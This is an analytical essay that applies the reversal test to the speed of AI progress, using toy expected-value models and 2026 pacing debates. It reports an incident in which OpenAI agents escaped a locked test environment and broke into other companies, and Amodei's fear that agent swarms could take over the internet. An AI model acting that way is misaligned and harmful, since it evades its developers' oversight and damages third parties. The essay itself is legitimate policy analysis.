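# The reversal test applied to the speed of AI progress

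## The reversal test and why it is asked of AI's speed

The reversal test is a method for checking whether a preference for leaving things as they are has a good reason behind it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for debates about improving human abilities through medicine, but it works for any quantity that people could increase or decrease, including the speed of AI progress. Many people think it would be a mistake to slow AI down, and many think it would be a mistake to speed it up. Anyone who holds both opinions must also think that AI is advancing at about the right speed. This may be true, but it is a strong claim about a technology whose effects are hard to predict, and the reversal test is a way of asking what supports it.

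Bostrom and Ord built the reversal test to expose status quo bias, the mistake of rating one option above another only because it is already in place. A person may keep a house or a routine out of fondness without making this mistake. Psychologists and economists have found signs of the bias in many experiments, and it becomes a danger when hard evidence is lacking. Nobody can work out all the long-run effects of a major social reform, and even if they could, people would disagree about whether those effects were good. People therefore judge partly by intuition, and any bias in their intuition carries over into their conclusions. Judgements about how fast AI should progress face the same problem.

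### The argument over pace in 2026

The pace of AI became an open political dispute in 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The letter, most of which appeared in the newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but does not request one now. In September five state legislators went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common pacing framework that third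 parties could verify. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an outright pause in a letter reprinted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The same article includes a remark by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the employees' letter, that the slowdown he had in mind would still leave AI advancing much faster than it does today. On the other side, President Trump has resisted slowing down for fear of giving China an advantage, and investors have tied a great deal of American wealth to AI's continued growth.

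Ordinary Americans are less divided than their politicians. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. Another 27% called the pace "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by the Associated Press reporters Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026). The reversal test examines the opinion of this last group. Some of them may have meant only that they had no strong complaint, and others may have been thinking of how fast AI is spreading through schools and offices, not how fast its abilities are growing. Still, about one adult in four holds this view, which is common enough to be worth testing.

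### The case of human intelligence

Bostrom and Ord imagine a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, and ask whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Many writers had judged that they would not be. They feared that cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons, that the enhanced might oppress everybody else, and that parents might find it harder to accept their children as they are. Other critics saw no gain at all, because if everybody became cleverer, nobody would get ahead.

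Supporters of enhancement could attribute these objections to a dislike of novelty, but Bostrom and Ord concede that opponents could accuse supporters of a weakness for it. To get past these accusations, they asked whether it would be good to lower intelligence by some safe method. They expected that the great majority of people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. The argument about getting ahead implies that a gain in intelligence shared by everybody is no gain. By the same reasoning, a general decline in intelligence should be harmless, which hardly anyone would accept.

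An opponent who rejects both changes has to believe that human intelligence happens to be at a local optimum, meaning a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. That may be true, but the opponent would need to explain why.

The general rule applies to anyone who judges that changing some quantity, or parameter, would have bad consequences overall. That person should then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they judge this to be bad overall as well, they must "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they cannot explain this adequately, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

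On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher applies the reversal test to an everyday example, a road with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Suppose most people oppose raising the limit to 70. If they also oppose lowering it to 50, they need to explain why 60 is best. Danaher admits that this looks banal, since people should have reasons for their beliefs anyway. But in practice the test changes who has to justify their position. The burden of proof usually falls on whoever proposes a change. Once they have offered some reason for it, the reversal test shifts the burden to those who want to keep things as they are.

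Since 2006, writers have applied the test to other subjects. The reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, mentions drugs that improve memory, and both that entry and the one on LessWrong, a site devoted to clear reasoning, mention human lifespan. Nobody seems to have applied the test by name to the pace of AI. The steps from intelligence to AI below are therefore new argument, not Bostrom and Ord's.

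### Four answers about AI

Let V(s) stand for how good the long-run consequences would be, all things considered, if AI advanced at speed s. Let s₀ be the present speed and d a small change in it. A person who compares the present speed with one slightly lower and one slightly higher will come, broadly, to one of four views:

- Slower is better: V(s₀ − d) > V(s₀).
- Faster is better: V(s₀ + d) > V(s₀).
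- Both are worse: V(s₀ − d) < V(s₀) and V(s₀ + d) < V(s₀).
- Cannot tell: the person finds neither change better, and has no verdict on at least one of them.

Senator Sanders belongs under "slower is better". He opposes speeding AI up and thinks it should go slower than it does now. He may be wrong, and he still has to defend his view, but an attachment to the present speed can't be what is misleading him. Bostrom and Ord wrote that the philosopher Michael Sandel, a critic of genetic enhancement, may pass the test in a similar way. Sandel objected to giving parents more influence over what their children are like, and he also seemed to think parents should have less influence than they already do.

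People who want faster AI progress also avoid the charge of status quo bias, because they don't claim that the present speed is best. Faster, Please's *AI acceleration* quotes a paper's argument that faster technological development generally helps humanity survive, because some inventions reduce dangers directly and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The paper is about technology in general, but a reader who accepts its argument for AI thinks the present speed is too low.

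Only "both are worse" implies that V falls on either side of s₀, making s₀ a local optimum, and the test asks a person to explain why it is one. The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body to the US government, once took this position on human life span, then backed away from it without explanation. In a report that Bostrom and Ord discuss, the Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It then wondered whether life spans had already grown too long, but said that it would not favour shortening them and denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord point out that if the Council had pressed the question, it could have decided that shorter lives would be preferable after all, that the present length is exactly right, or that longer lives would be good.

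"Cannot tell" is the most modest of the four answers, and it escapes the test because it contains no judgement that both changes are bad. But not knowing whether slower or faster AI progress would turn out better is not enough reason to oppose every proposal to change its speed. Opposing them all in practice treats the present speed as the best available, and a person who cannot tell is ignorant about that speed too. There may be good reasons for caution under uncertainty, but they have to go beyond the uncertainty itself. Not everyone accepts that the matter is beyond estimate. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models when it would be best to develop superintelligence.

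It takes care to sort real opinions into these four groups. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, reports that among people worried about the dangers of AI, not actively speeding it up was a popular principle, while actively slowing it down was rarely considered. These attitudes look like an ideal target for the reversal test, but the reasons Grace lists for rejecting a slowdown are of different kinds. One is that fast progress is better for safety, perhaps because it makes AI's development smoother. People who believe this should want more speed, and need to explain why they wouldn't actively speed AI up, but they are not defending the present speed. Another reason is that particular ways of slowing AI down do too much harm. For example, a safety researcher who refuses to work on making AI more capable loses experience that would help with making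 it safe. Someone can object to such a method while wishing that AI were moving more slowly. The test applies only to people who think that the lower speed itself would be worse, however it came about.

### What the test leaves open

In the intelligence case, the reversal test seems to lead to a recommendation. Almost nobody can accept that lowering intelligence would be good (Bostrom and Ord note that practically everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint in order to become duller), so a person who gives up the belief that raising and lowering it are both bad has to favour raising it. With AI, a defender of the present speed who can't explain why both changes would be bad may decide that progress should be slower or that it should be faster, and sensible people hold each of these views. The test gives that person a reason to abandon the present speed, but choosing a direction requires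 arguments about AI.

The test also deals only with consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave room for deontological constraints, which are moral rules that hold whatever the results. Someone might think that governments have no right to forbid research, and that companies have no right to expose the public to greater risks without its consent. This person would oppose both a compulsory slowdown and a reckless acceleration without claiming that any speed has the best results. The test doesn't apply to these objections, but it would apply if the person also claimed that either change would turn out badly.

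Failing the reversal test is only grounds for suspicion, since someone may be right that the present speed is best without being able to explain why. The test can also be passed. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a treatment that would make everybody four inches taller. It would be reasonable to decline both this treatment and its opposite, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and there is no obvious benefit to justify the cost of replacing them. Whether something comparable holds for AI is an empirical question, and defenders of the present speed may offer evidence that it does.

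How much the reversal test demands of a person depends on the size of the changes they reject. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that the test's result is less definite when the proposed changes are very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. This matters for AI, where the proposals tend to be drastic. Someone who opposes both a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration has said only that some speed in between is better than either extreme, which is easy to believe and doesn't imply that the present speed is special. To find out whether this person is committed to the present speed, one has to ask about AI advancing a tenth more slowly and a tenth faster.

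## Why the present value of something is rarely the best one

People who reject changes in both directions bear a burden of proof because their position seems to depend on a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this with a graph. The horizontal axis shows possible values of a quantity, such as human intelligence, and the height of the curve shows how good the consequences for society would be at each value. The curve has a few peaks with long slopes between them. Anywhere on a slope, a small step in one direction makes things better and a small step in the other makes them worse. Both steps make things worse only at the top of a peak. Since most points on the curve are not peaks, it would be surprising if the present value happened to be at one.

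This reasoning assumes that the quantity can vary smoothly over a wide range and that nothing has steered its present value towards a peak. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have done this for the size of the heart relative to the body. In *Normal Human Variation* (2013), the philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that many other traits are not like the heart. They discuss serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. The ethicist John Harris had objected to raising people's serotonin with an antidepressant, arguing that it made their moral judgement worse. Kahane and Savulescu reply that everybody already has some serotonin, so the question is how much is best. They find it highly implausible that the present level is ideal, because evolution favours reproduction rather than good moral judgement.

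Like a person's serotonin level, the speed of AI progress must have some value, even if that value is zero, so the question of which speed is best always applies.

### How big the coincidence is

Bostrom and Ord put no numbers on the coincidence, but a made-up example gives a sense of its size. Suppose all anyone knows is that the best speed for AI progress lies somewhere between a quarter of today's speed and four times today's speed. Suppose also that equal ratios have equal chances, so that the best speed is as likely to lie between half of today's speed and today's speed as between today's speed and double. (This is what it means to spread the possibilities evenly on a logarithmic scale.) The chance that the best speed lies within 10% of today's is then

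ln(1.1 / 0.9) / ln(4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. The table gives the chance for other distances from today's speed, and for a wider range of possible best speeds.

| Distance from today's speed | Best speed lies between a quarter and four times today's | Best speed lies between a tenth and ten times today's |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Within 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Within 25% | 18% | 11% |
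| Within a factor of two | 50% | 30% |
| Within a factor of four | 100% | 60% |

The logarithmic scale makes little difference. If the possibilities were spread evenly on an ordinary scale from a quarter to four times today's speed, the best speed would have about a 5% chance of being within 10% of today's and a 40% chance of being within a factor of two. The width of the range matters more. If someone is sure that the best speed lies between 0.9 and 1.1 times today's, it is no coincidence on their view that today's speed is close to the best, but they need to justify that view.

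A 7% chance that the best speed lies within 10% of today's means odds of about thirteen to one against. To make it more likely than not, a defender of the present speed needs evidence that is about thirteen times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. An argument that today's pace has certain advantages usually won't be that strong, because a pace 30% slower or faster might well have the same advantages. Someone who claims only that the best speed lies within a factor of two of today's starts at even odds and needs hardly any evidence.

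The curve relating the speed of AI progress to its value may have several peaks, which makes it more likely that today's speed is near one. If there were three, each placed at random on a logarithmic scale between a quarter of today's speed and four times it, the chance that at least one was within 10% of today's speed would rise to about 20%. But being near a peak would then do less to justify today's speed, because another peak might be higher. Someone could correctly reject every small change and still have no answer to a proposal to double or halve the speed.

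### Why rejecting large changes proves little

If a smooth curve of value against speed is higher at today's speed than at some lower speed and some higher speed, it must peak somewhere between those two, but not necessarily at today's speed. If the lower and higher speeds are 0.9 and 1.1 times today's, this hardly matters, because the peak has to be close to today's speed. If they are far apart, the peak could be far from today's speed, which is why Bostrom and Ord add a caveat about large changes.

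Another drastic proposal of 2026, besides Senator Sanders's pause, is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay would spread about four years of progress over fourteen, so AI would advance on average at less than a third of the expected speed.

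People fear even larger speed-ups. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, expects that once AI systems do all the work of AI research, improvements that now take three to six months will arrive at least every 24 hours, roughly a hundredfold acceleration. Hammond may be very wrong. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* cites a forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032, but adds that the evidence on how much this will speed up progress is still unclear.

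In the made-up example, the best speed is certain to lie between a full pause and a fourfold speed-up, so a person who rejects both does not yet bear any burden of proof. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explained the employees' letter about pacing with a comparison, also found in thezvi's article, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. A driver who wants neither the brakes nor the rocket may still think 50 or 80 would be better than 65.

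As a questioner brings the two rejected speeds closer together, most careful people will at some point say they can't tell whether either is worse than the present one. Even specialists would find it very hard to forecast the effects of a 10% difference in the speed of AI. The burden of proof is therefore heaviest for the claim that the present speed is better than slightly faster and slower ones, which few people who have thought about it would make with confidence, and light for the judgements they do make about larger differences. Someone who tells a pollster that the pace is "about right" may have a narrow or a very wide range of speeds in mind, and the answer doesn't show which.

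### A best bet need not be the best speed

A person can reject small changes in both directions without believing that today's speed is the best one. This is the main gap in the coincidence argument. Bostrom and Ord's graph shows how good each value really is, but nobody knows what the graph looks like for AI. People have to judge by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A change in either direction can lower the expected value even when today's speed is certainly not the best.

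Suppose today's speed is 1, the best speed is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, and the value of any speed is minus the square of its distance from the best one. Speed 1 is 0.5 away in both cases, so its expected value is −0.25. Speed 0.8 is either 0.3 or 0.7 away, so its expected value is −(0.09 + 0.49)/2 = −0.29, and the same is true of speed 1.2. Someone who doesn't know whether the best speed is 0.5 or 1.5 therefore does better in expectation by keeping today's speed than by making either change, even though they know today's speed isn't the best.

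A small shift in the probabilities changes the answer. The last column of the table shows the expected values if the chance that 0.5 is the best speed rises to 60%.

| Speed | Equal chances | 60% chance that 0.5 is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.1 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| 1.2 | −0.29 | −0.33 |

The best bet is now 0.9. When value falls with the square of the distance from the best speed, the best bet is the average of the possible best speeds weighted by their probabilities, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5. Today's speed is the best bet only if it equals that average. Someone who defends today's speed this way doesn't have to show that the best speed is close to it, but does have to explain why their uncertainty centres on it.

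In the table, a person who puts the chance at 60% and considers only changes of 20% will find that slowing down is no improvement and speeding up is worse. They could easily conclude that today's speed is as good as any. They would have to consider a smaller change to see that they have a reason to slow down. So rejecting very large changes proves little, and even a 20% change can be too big to reveal an improvement.

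But the gain from finding it is small. Moving from 1 to 0.9 raises the expected value by 0.01, while not knowing which speed is best still lowers it by 0.24. Someone in this position should care more about learning which speed is best, and being able to change speed once they know, than about a slight correction now. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) took a similar view. They said that it was hard to predict how much automated AI research would accelerate progress, and that the world might need "the option to buy time".

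The example also depends on large mistakes doing disproportionate harm. If harm grew in proportion to the distance from the best speed, equal chances for 0.5 and 1.5 would make every speed from 0.5 to 1.5 an equally good bet, and a 60% chance for 0.5 would make 0.5 the best choice. If harm rose steeply at first and then levelled off, today's speed would be the worst choice in that range, and a small step in either direction would be an improvement. Harm might well follow this pattern if people lose control of AI above a certain speed, because going even faster would add little to the damage. Defending the present speed as a hedge therefore requires an opinion about how harm grows as well as about where the best speed is likely to be.

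A person who knows nothing about the best speed of AI progress can treat faster and slower alike in more than one way. Suppose they spread their uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a quarter of today's speed to four times it. The best speed is then equally likely to lie above or below today's, yet its average is about 1.35 times today's. They should want AI to go about a third faster if value falls with the square of the ordinary distance from the best speed, but to keep today's speed if value falls with the square of the distance on the logarithmic scale. Ignorance about the best speed does not settle which of these is right.

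If AI had been progressing at half its actual speed for the past few years, would the person's uncertainty have centred on that lower speed? If so, their estimate depends on the present speed, and they need to explain why the present speed is informative about the best one. Real changes in speed raise the same question. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, commented on signing the employees' statement that "the pace of progress is itself accelerating". If that is right, anyone who thought that last year's speed was the best bet, and has learned nothing since that favours a higher one, should now want AI to slow down a little. There may be respectable reasons to favour whatever speed exists, such as having some experience of it, but anyone who favours it has to give them.

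### Steve Clarke's criticisms

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke observes that many philosophers have used the test to accuse people of status quo bias. Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their statement of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also argues that they overlook a way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose. The paper is about human intelligence, and the applications to AI that follow are not Clarke's.

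The reversal test's wording causes trouble when the quantity is AI's speed. Bostrom and Ord tell a person who rejects one change to consider a change "in the opposite direction", without saying how large it should be. Someone who rejects a fourfold speed-up could consider either a pause or a 1% slowdown, and the two answers would reveal very different things. Bostrom and Ord also refer to changes that would have bad consequences, rather than changes that are bad bets. A version for AI could fix both problems by naming one slower speed and one faster speed, and asking anyone who thinks both are worse bets than today's speed to explain why. The closer together the two speeds are, the more the person has to explain.

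People who defend the present value of something have to show that no available change is worth making, but they don't have to prove that the present value is the best one. Bostrom and Ord's own examples support this: they note that the United States might sensibly keep its customary units of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. In the case of AI, showing that no available change of speed is worth making is easier than proving that today's speed is ideal, but it still requires some estimate of the benefits of a different speed and the drawbacks of changing to it.

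Another dispute is about who should carry the burden of proof. Kahane and Savulescu suspect that people often reason that since we don't know what would be better, we should stay where we are. *Limits to human enhancement* replies that the burden falls instead on whoever claims that a change would be an improvement. It is fair to ask this of Senator Sanders, and of anyone who wants AI to go faster. But this reply protects only people who haven't made up their minds, because saying that both changes would make things worse is also a claim, and a stronger one than doubting the case for change.

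Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, agrees that status quo bias can make people too pessimistic about new technology, but argues that opposing influences may be just as strong. Hofmann calls these influences progress bias and proposes a separate test for it. This addition is useful for AI because people who simply want more speed pass the reversal test, but could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the status quo.

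A conservative may admit that a different value would be better than the present one and still oppose trying to reach it, because the attempt is likely to go wrong. In *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, Browne and Clarke (2019) argue that this defence of the status quo is weaker than conservatives believe. They point out that familiar methods of improvement can backfire too. Religion, an old method of self-improvement, has led to wars and persecution. Some harm can also be undone. When households first got electricity, uninsulated wires killed many people, but the danger shrank quickly as people grew used to electricity. Researchers can run controlled trials before they offer an enhancement to everybody. Conservatives cite the failure of communist planned economies but tend to overlook successes such as the Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Europe after the Second World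 War.

Some of these replies carry over to AI better than others. The present speed can certainly backfire. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, and this happened without any change of pace. The reply about trials carries over less well. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so a single company can try out a pause. But much of the worry about a general slowdown concerns what rivals and other countries would do, which would become clear only once the slowdown was under way. Browne and Clarke concede that small trials can't reveal effects that appear only on a mass scale.

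The risk that a change will backfire and prove irreversible differs between slowing AI development and speeding it up. A government can lift a limit on development, but it can't make people forget how to build a system that turned out to be dangerous. A slowdown also causes permanent harm, for instance to patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. Anyone who cites the risk of irreversible harm to reject both changes therefore has to argue against each separately.

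One of Bostrom and Ord's own footnotes gives some support to Clarke's remaining claim, that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. If a person's welfare is average for their society, making them better off would create inequality, and so would making them worse off. Their present welfare is therefore at a local optimum with respect to equality, and this doesn't require a coincidence.

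A company that is level with its competitors is in a similar position. If it slows down, it falls behind, and if it speeds up, it may provoke the others to race harder. Its managers can reject both changes without believing that the industry is moving at the right speed, so their rejection is little evidence of which speed they think best. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone. The coincidence argument has more force when applied to the leading companies together, because they have no rival outside the group whose pace could give them a reason to keep their present speed.

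## Which speed is meant, and measured against what

The calculations in the last section set today's speed of AI progress at 1 to test whether 0.9 or 1.1 would be better. Doing this in earnest requires deciding what to measure, and then which speed to count as 1. People who argue about the pace of AI make these choices differently, often without mentioning them, and some of their disagreements arise only from that difference.

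### Ways of measuring the speed

One approach is to measure what developers put into AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together these gains are equivalent to an eleven- to fourteenfold yearly increase in computing power with no change in algorithms. Both estimates stop before 2026.

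METR tries to measure the output of AI development. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to AI systems, and estimate the length of task, in human working time, that each system can finish in half its attempts. In their older figures, this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Early in 2026 they added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and estimated growth rose to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an article about the revision. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months and the start of the faster trend in 2024.

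Counted in doublings, progress became about twice as fast, because something that grows 3.3-fold in a year doubles 1.7 times and something that grows tenfold doubles 3.3 times. Comparing the growth factors instead makes the increase look threefold. Proposals to slow down have the same ambiguity. "Half the speed" could mean half as many doublings, so that task lengths grow 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, or half the growth factor, so that they grow fivefold. From here on, "twice as fast" means twice as many doublings a year, or twice as many points on a benchmark scale.

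The closest look at the present speed comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

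Reasonable analysts could arrive at different estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. To explain the lower figure, the METR team suggested that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start.

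The measures give different dates for when AI progress sped up. On the task-length chart, the faster trend starts in 2024. METR's comparison period for Anthropic also starts in 2024, so if both are right, progress in the company's models sped up a second time after October 2025. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's figures so far suggest the opposite. The METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so anybody who tracked only computing power would have missed it.

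Speed can also be measured by how often new models appear. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expected models that significantly raise the stakes to appear every couple of weeks. Samuel Hammond fitted a line to past release dates and got one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that such a schedule made sense and suspected that most new models would be private by then. Public release counts can mislead because they leave out private models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Someone who counted its public releases would see a company slowing down during a period when its internal progress had roughly doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, makes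 a similar point about test scores in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He concedes that someone who saw only public models could attribute the change to a single jump, but argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

AI is spreading through the economy much more slowly than any of this. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 44.6% a year earlier.

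| Measure | Speed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training leading models | 4 to 5 times a year | 2010 to 2024 |
| Gains from algorithms | 2.8 times a year | 2012 to 2023 |
| Length of tasks AI can finish | 3.3 times a year, then about 10 | Before and after the 2024 change of trend |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Since October 2025 |
| New frontier models | One every couple of weeks | Mid-2026 |
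| US adults using generative AI | 1.2 times a year | August 2024 to August 2025 |

Which measure to use depends on the worry. A person who fears that people will lose control of AI should look at the abilities of the most advanced models, released or not. A person who fears for jobs or schools should look at how fast people take AI up, and may reach the opposite verdict on whether progress is too fast. Most of the argument over pacing is about the abilities of the most advanced systems, which are becoming harder to track. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Hammond had already complained that METR could not evaluate how well models work on their own beyond about 13 hours. If AI accelerates further, the reversal test may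 have to rely on a quantity that nobody can measure reliably.

### Why one dial is too few

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research on its successors. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to working on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), security and protection against misuse, and more than 100 others were following. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

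A single figure for "the speed of AI" would not show that Anthropic's work on more capable models has slowed while its safety work has sped up, or that the many people who already use Claude have lost only earlier access to the next version.

A small model shows how the reversal test can mislead when it is run on one speed alone. Let c be the speed at which AI's abilities grow and a the speed of safety work, both equal to 1 today. Suppose the benefits rise in proportion to c, while the harm rises with the square of c but falls as safety work gets faster:

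V = 2c − c²/a

With a held at 1, V is 1 when c is 1, and 0.99 when c is either 0.9 or 1.1. The present speed is the best one, and a person who rejects both changes is right. But if a company moves staff from one kind of work to the other, so that c falls to 0.9 and a rises to 1.2, V rises to 1.8 − 0.81/1.2 = 1.125. And if safety work could go twice as fast, the best value of c would also double, to 2. The defender of today's speed has passed the test on c but overlooked a better policy that changes both speeds.

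Regulators could adjust the two speeds separately. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as one option, requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to alignment and safety, and the idea appeals to Mowshowitz. Such a rule would slow frontier development only to the extent that it took computing power away from it.

Treating AI progress as if it had a single speed can also make people look biased when they are not. thezvi describes the signatories of the employees' letter as wanting better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Someone with these wishes might say no when asked whether AI should slow down, because they think of a hospital getting a diagnostic tool three years late. They might also say no when asked whether it should speed up, because they think of a race to superintelligence. They would seem to be defending today's speed,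 but they want the frontier to move more slowly and everyday use to spread faster. The test is fair only if both questions are about the same speed.

### The present rate, the default path and earlier rates

The test needs a baseline as well as a measure. Bostrom and Ord point out that the status quo can mean either the current value of a quantity or whatever results if nobody intervenes. For human intelligence the two are nearly the same, since it would not change much in the near future without intervention. Bostrom and Ord had to imagine a poisoned water supply to separate them in their extended version of the test.

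For AI, the present rate and the default path actually differ. The present rate is how fast AI is advancing now, and the default path is how that speed would change if nobody took new steps to alter it. Most people close to the subject expect it to rise. Some economic models predict that once AI agents can automate AI research, many years of progress at the current rate could shrink into months, according to the summary of METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The METR team at Anthropic attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI itself, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that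 year.

Still, the default path is a forecast, and forecasts of AI research have been poor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up work at the laboratories by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His estimate was too low, but the next forecast could be too high. Amodei said in November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future.

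Earlier rates are another baseline, and perhaps the one most people have in mind. METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic's models improved half as fast from March 2024 to October 2025 as they do now, and its range of a 1.3- to 3-fold speedup implies between a third and three-quarters as fast. Somebody who wants AI to keep progressing at the speed they are used to may therefore well be asking for a substantial slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) uses a slightly different baseline, "last year", which leaves out the first nine or ten months of METR's comparison period.

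### What the advocates of pacing want

In their letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees ask the US government to back an international effort to create the technical means and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They don't specify a speed or a date. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of 28 July, ranging from 1.9% at DeepMind to 9.8% at Anthropic. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

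The letter's wording is narrower than much of the discussion about it. The letter concerns automated AI development, so a hospital that buys a chatbot is outside its scope. The signatories say companies are under pressure not to slow "that acceleration", meaning the increase in speed that automated research would bring. A person can want less acceleration and still want AI to progress faster next year than it does now.

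Dean Ball, who signed, holds this view. He wrote that most signatories he knew, himself included, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". In his comment on signing, he said he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI development, only that there should be a plan for how to do it. Other signatories would go further: Leo Gao wants to slow the race down, and Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. The letter is compatible with all these positions because it calls for a way to slow AI development and leaves the speed to be decided later.

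In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, but added that progress would still seem fast. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the break-in by OpenAI's agents that came to light in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of equally badly behaved but more capable agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale.

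His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
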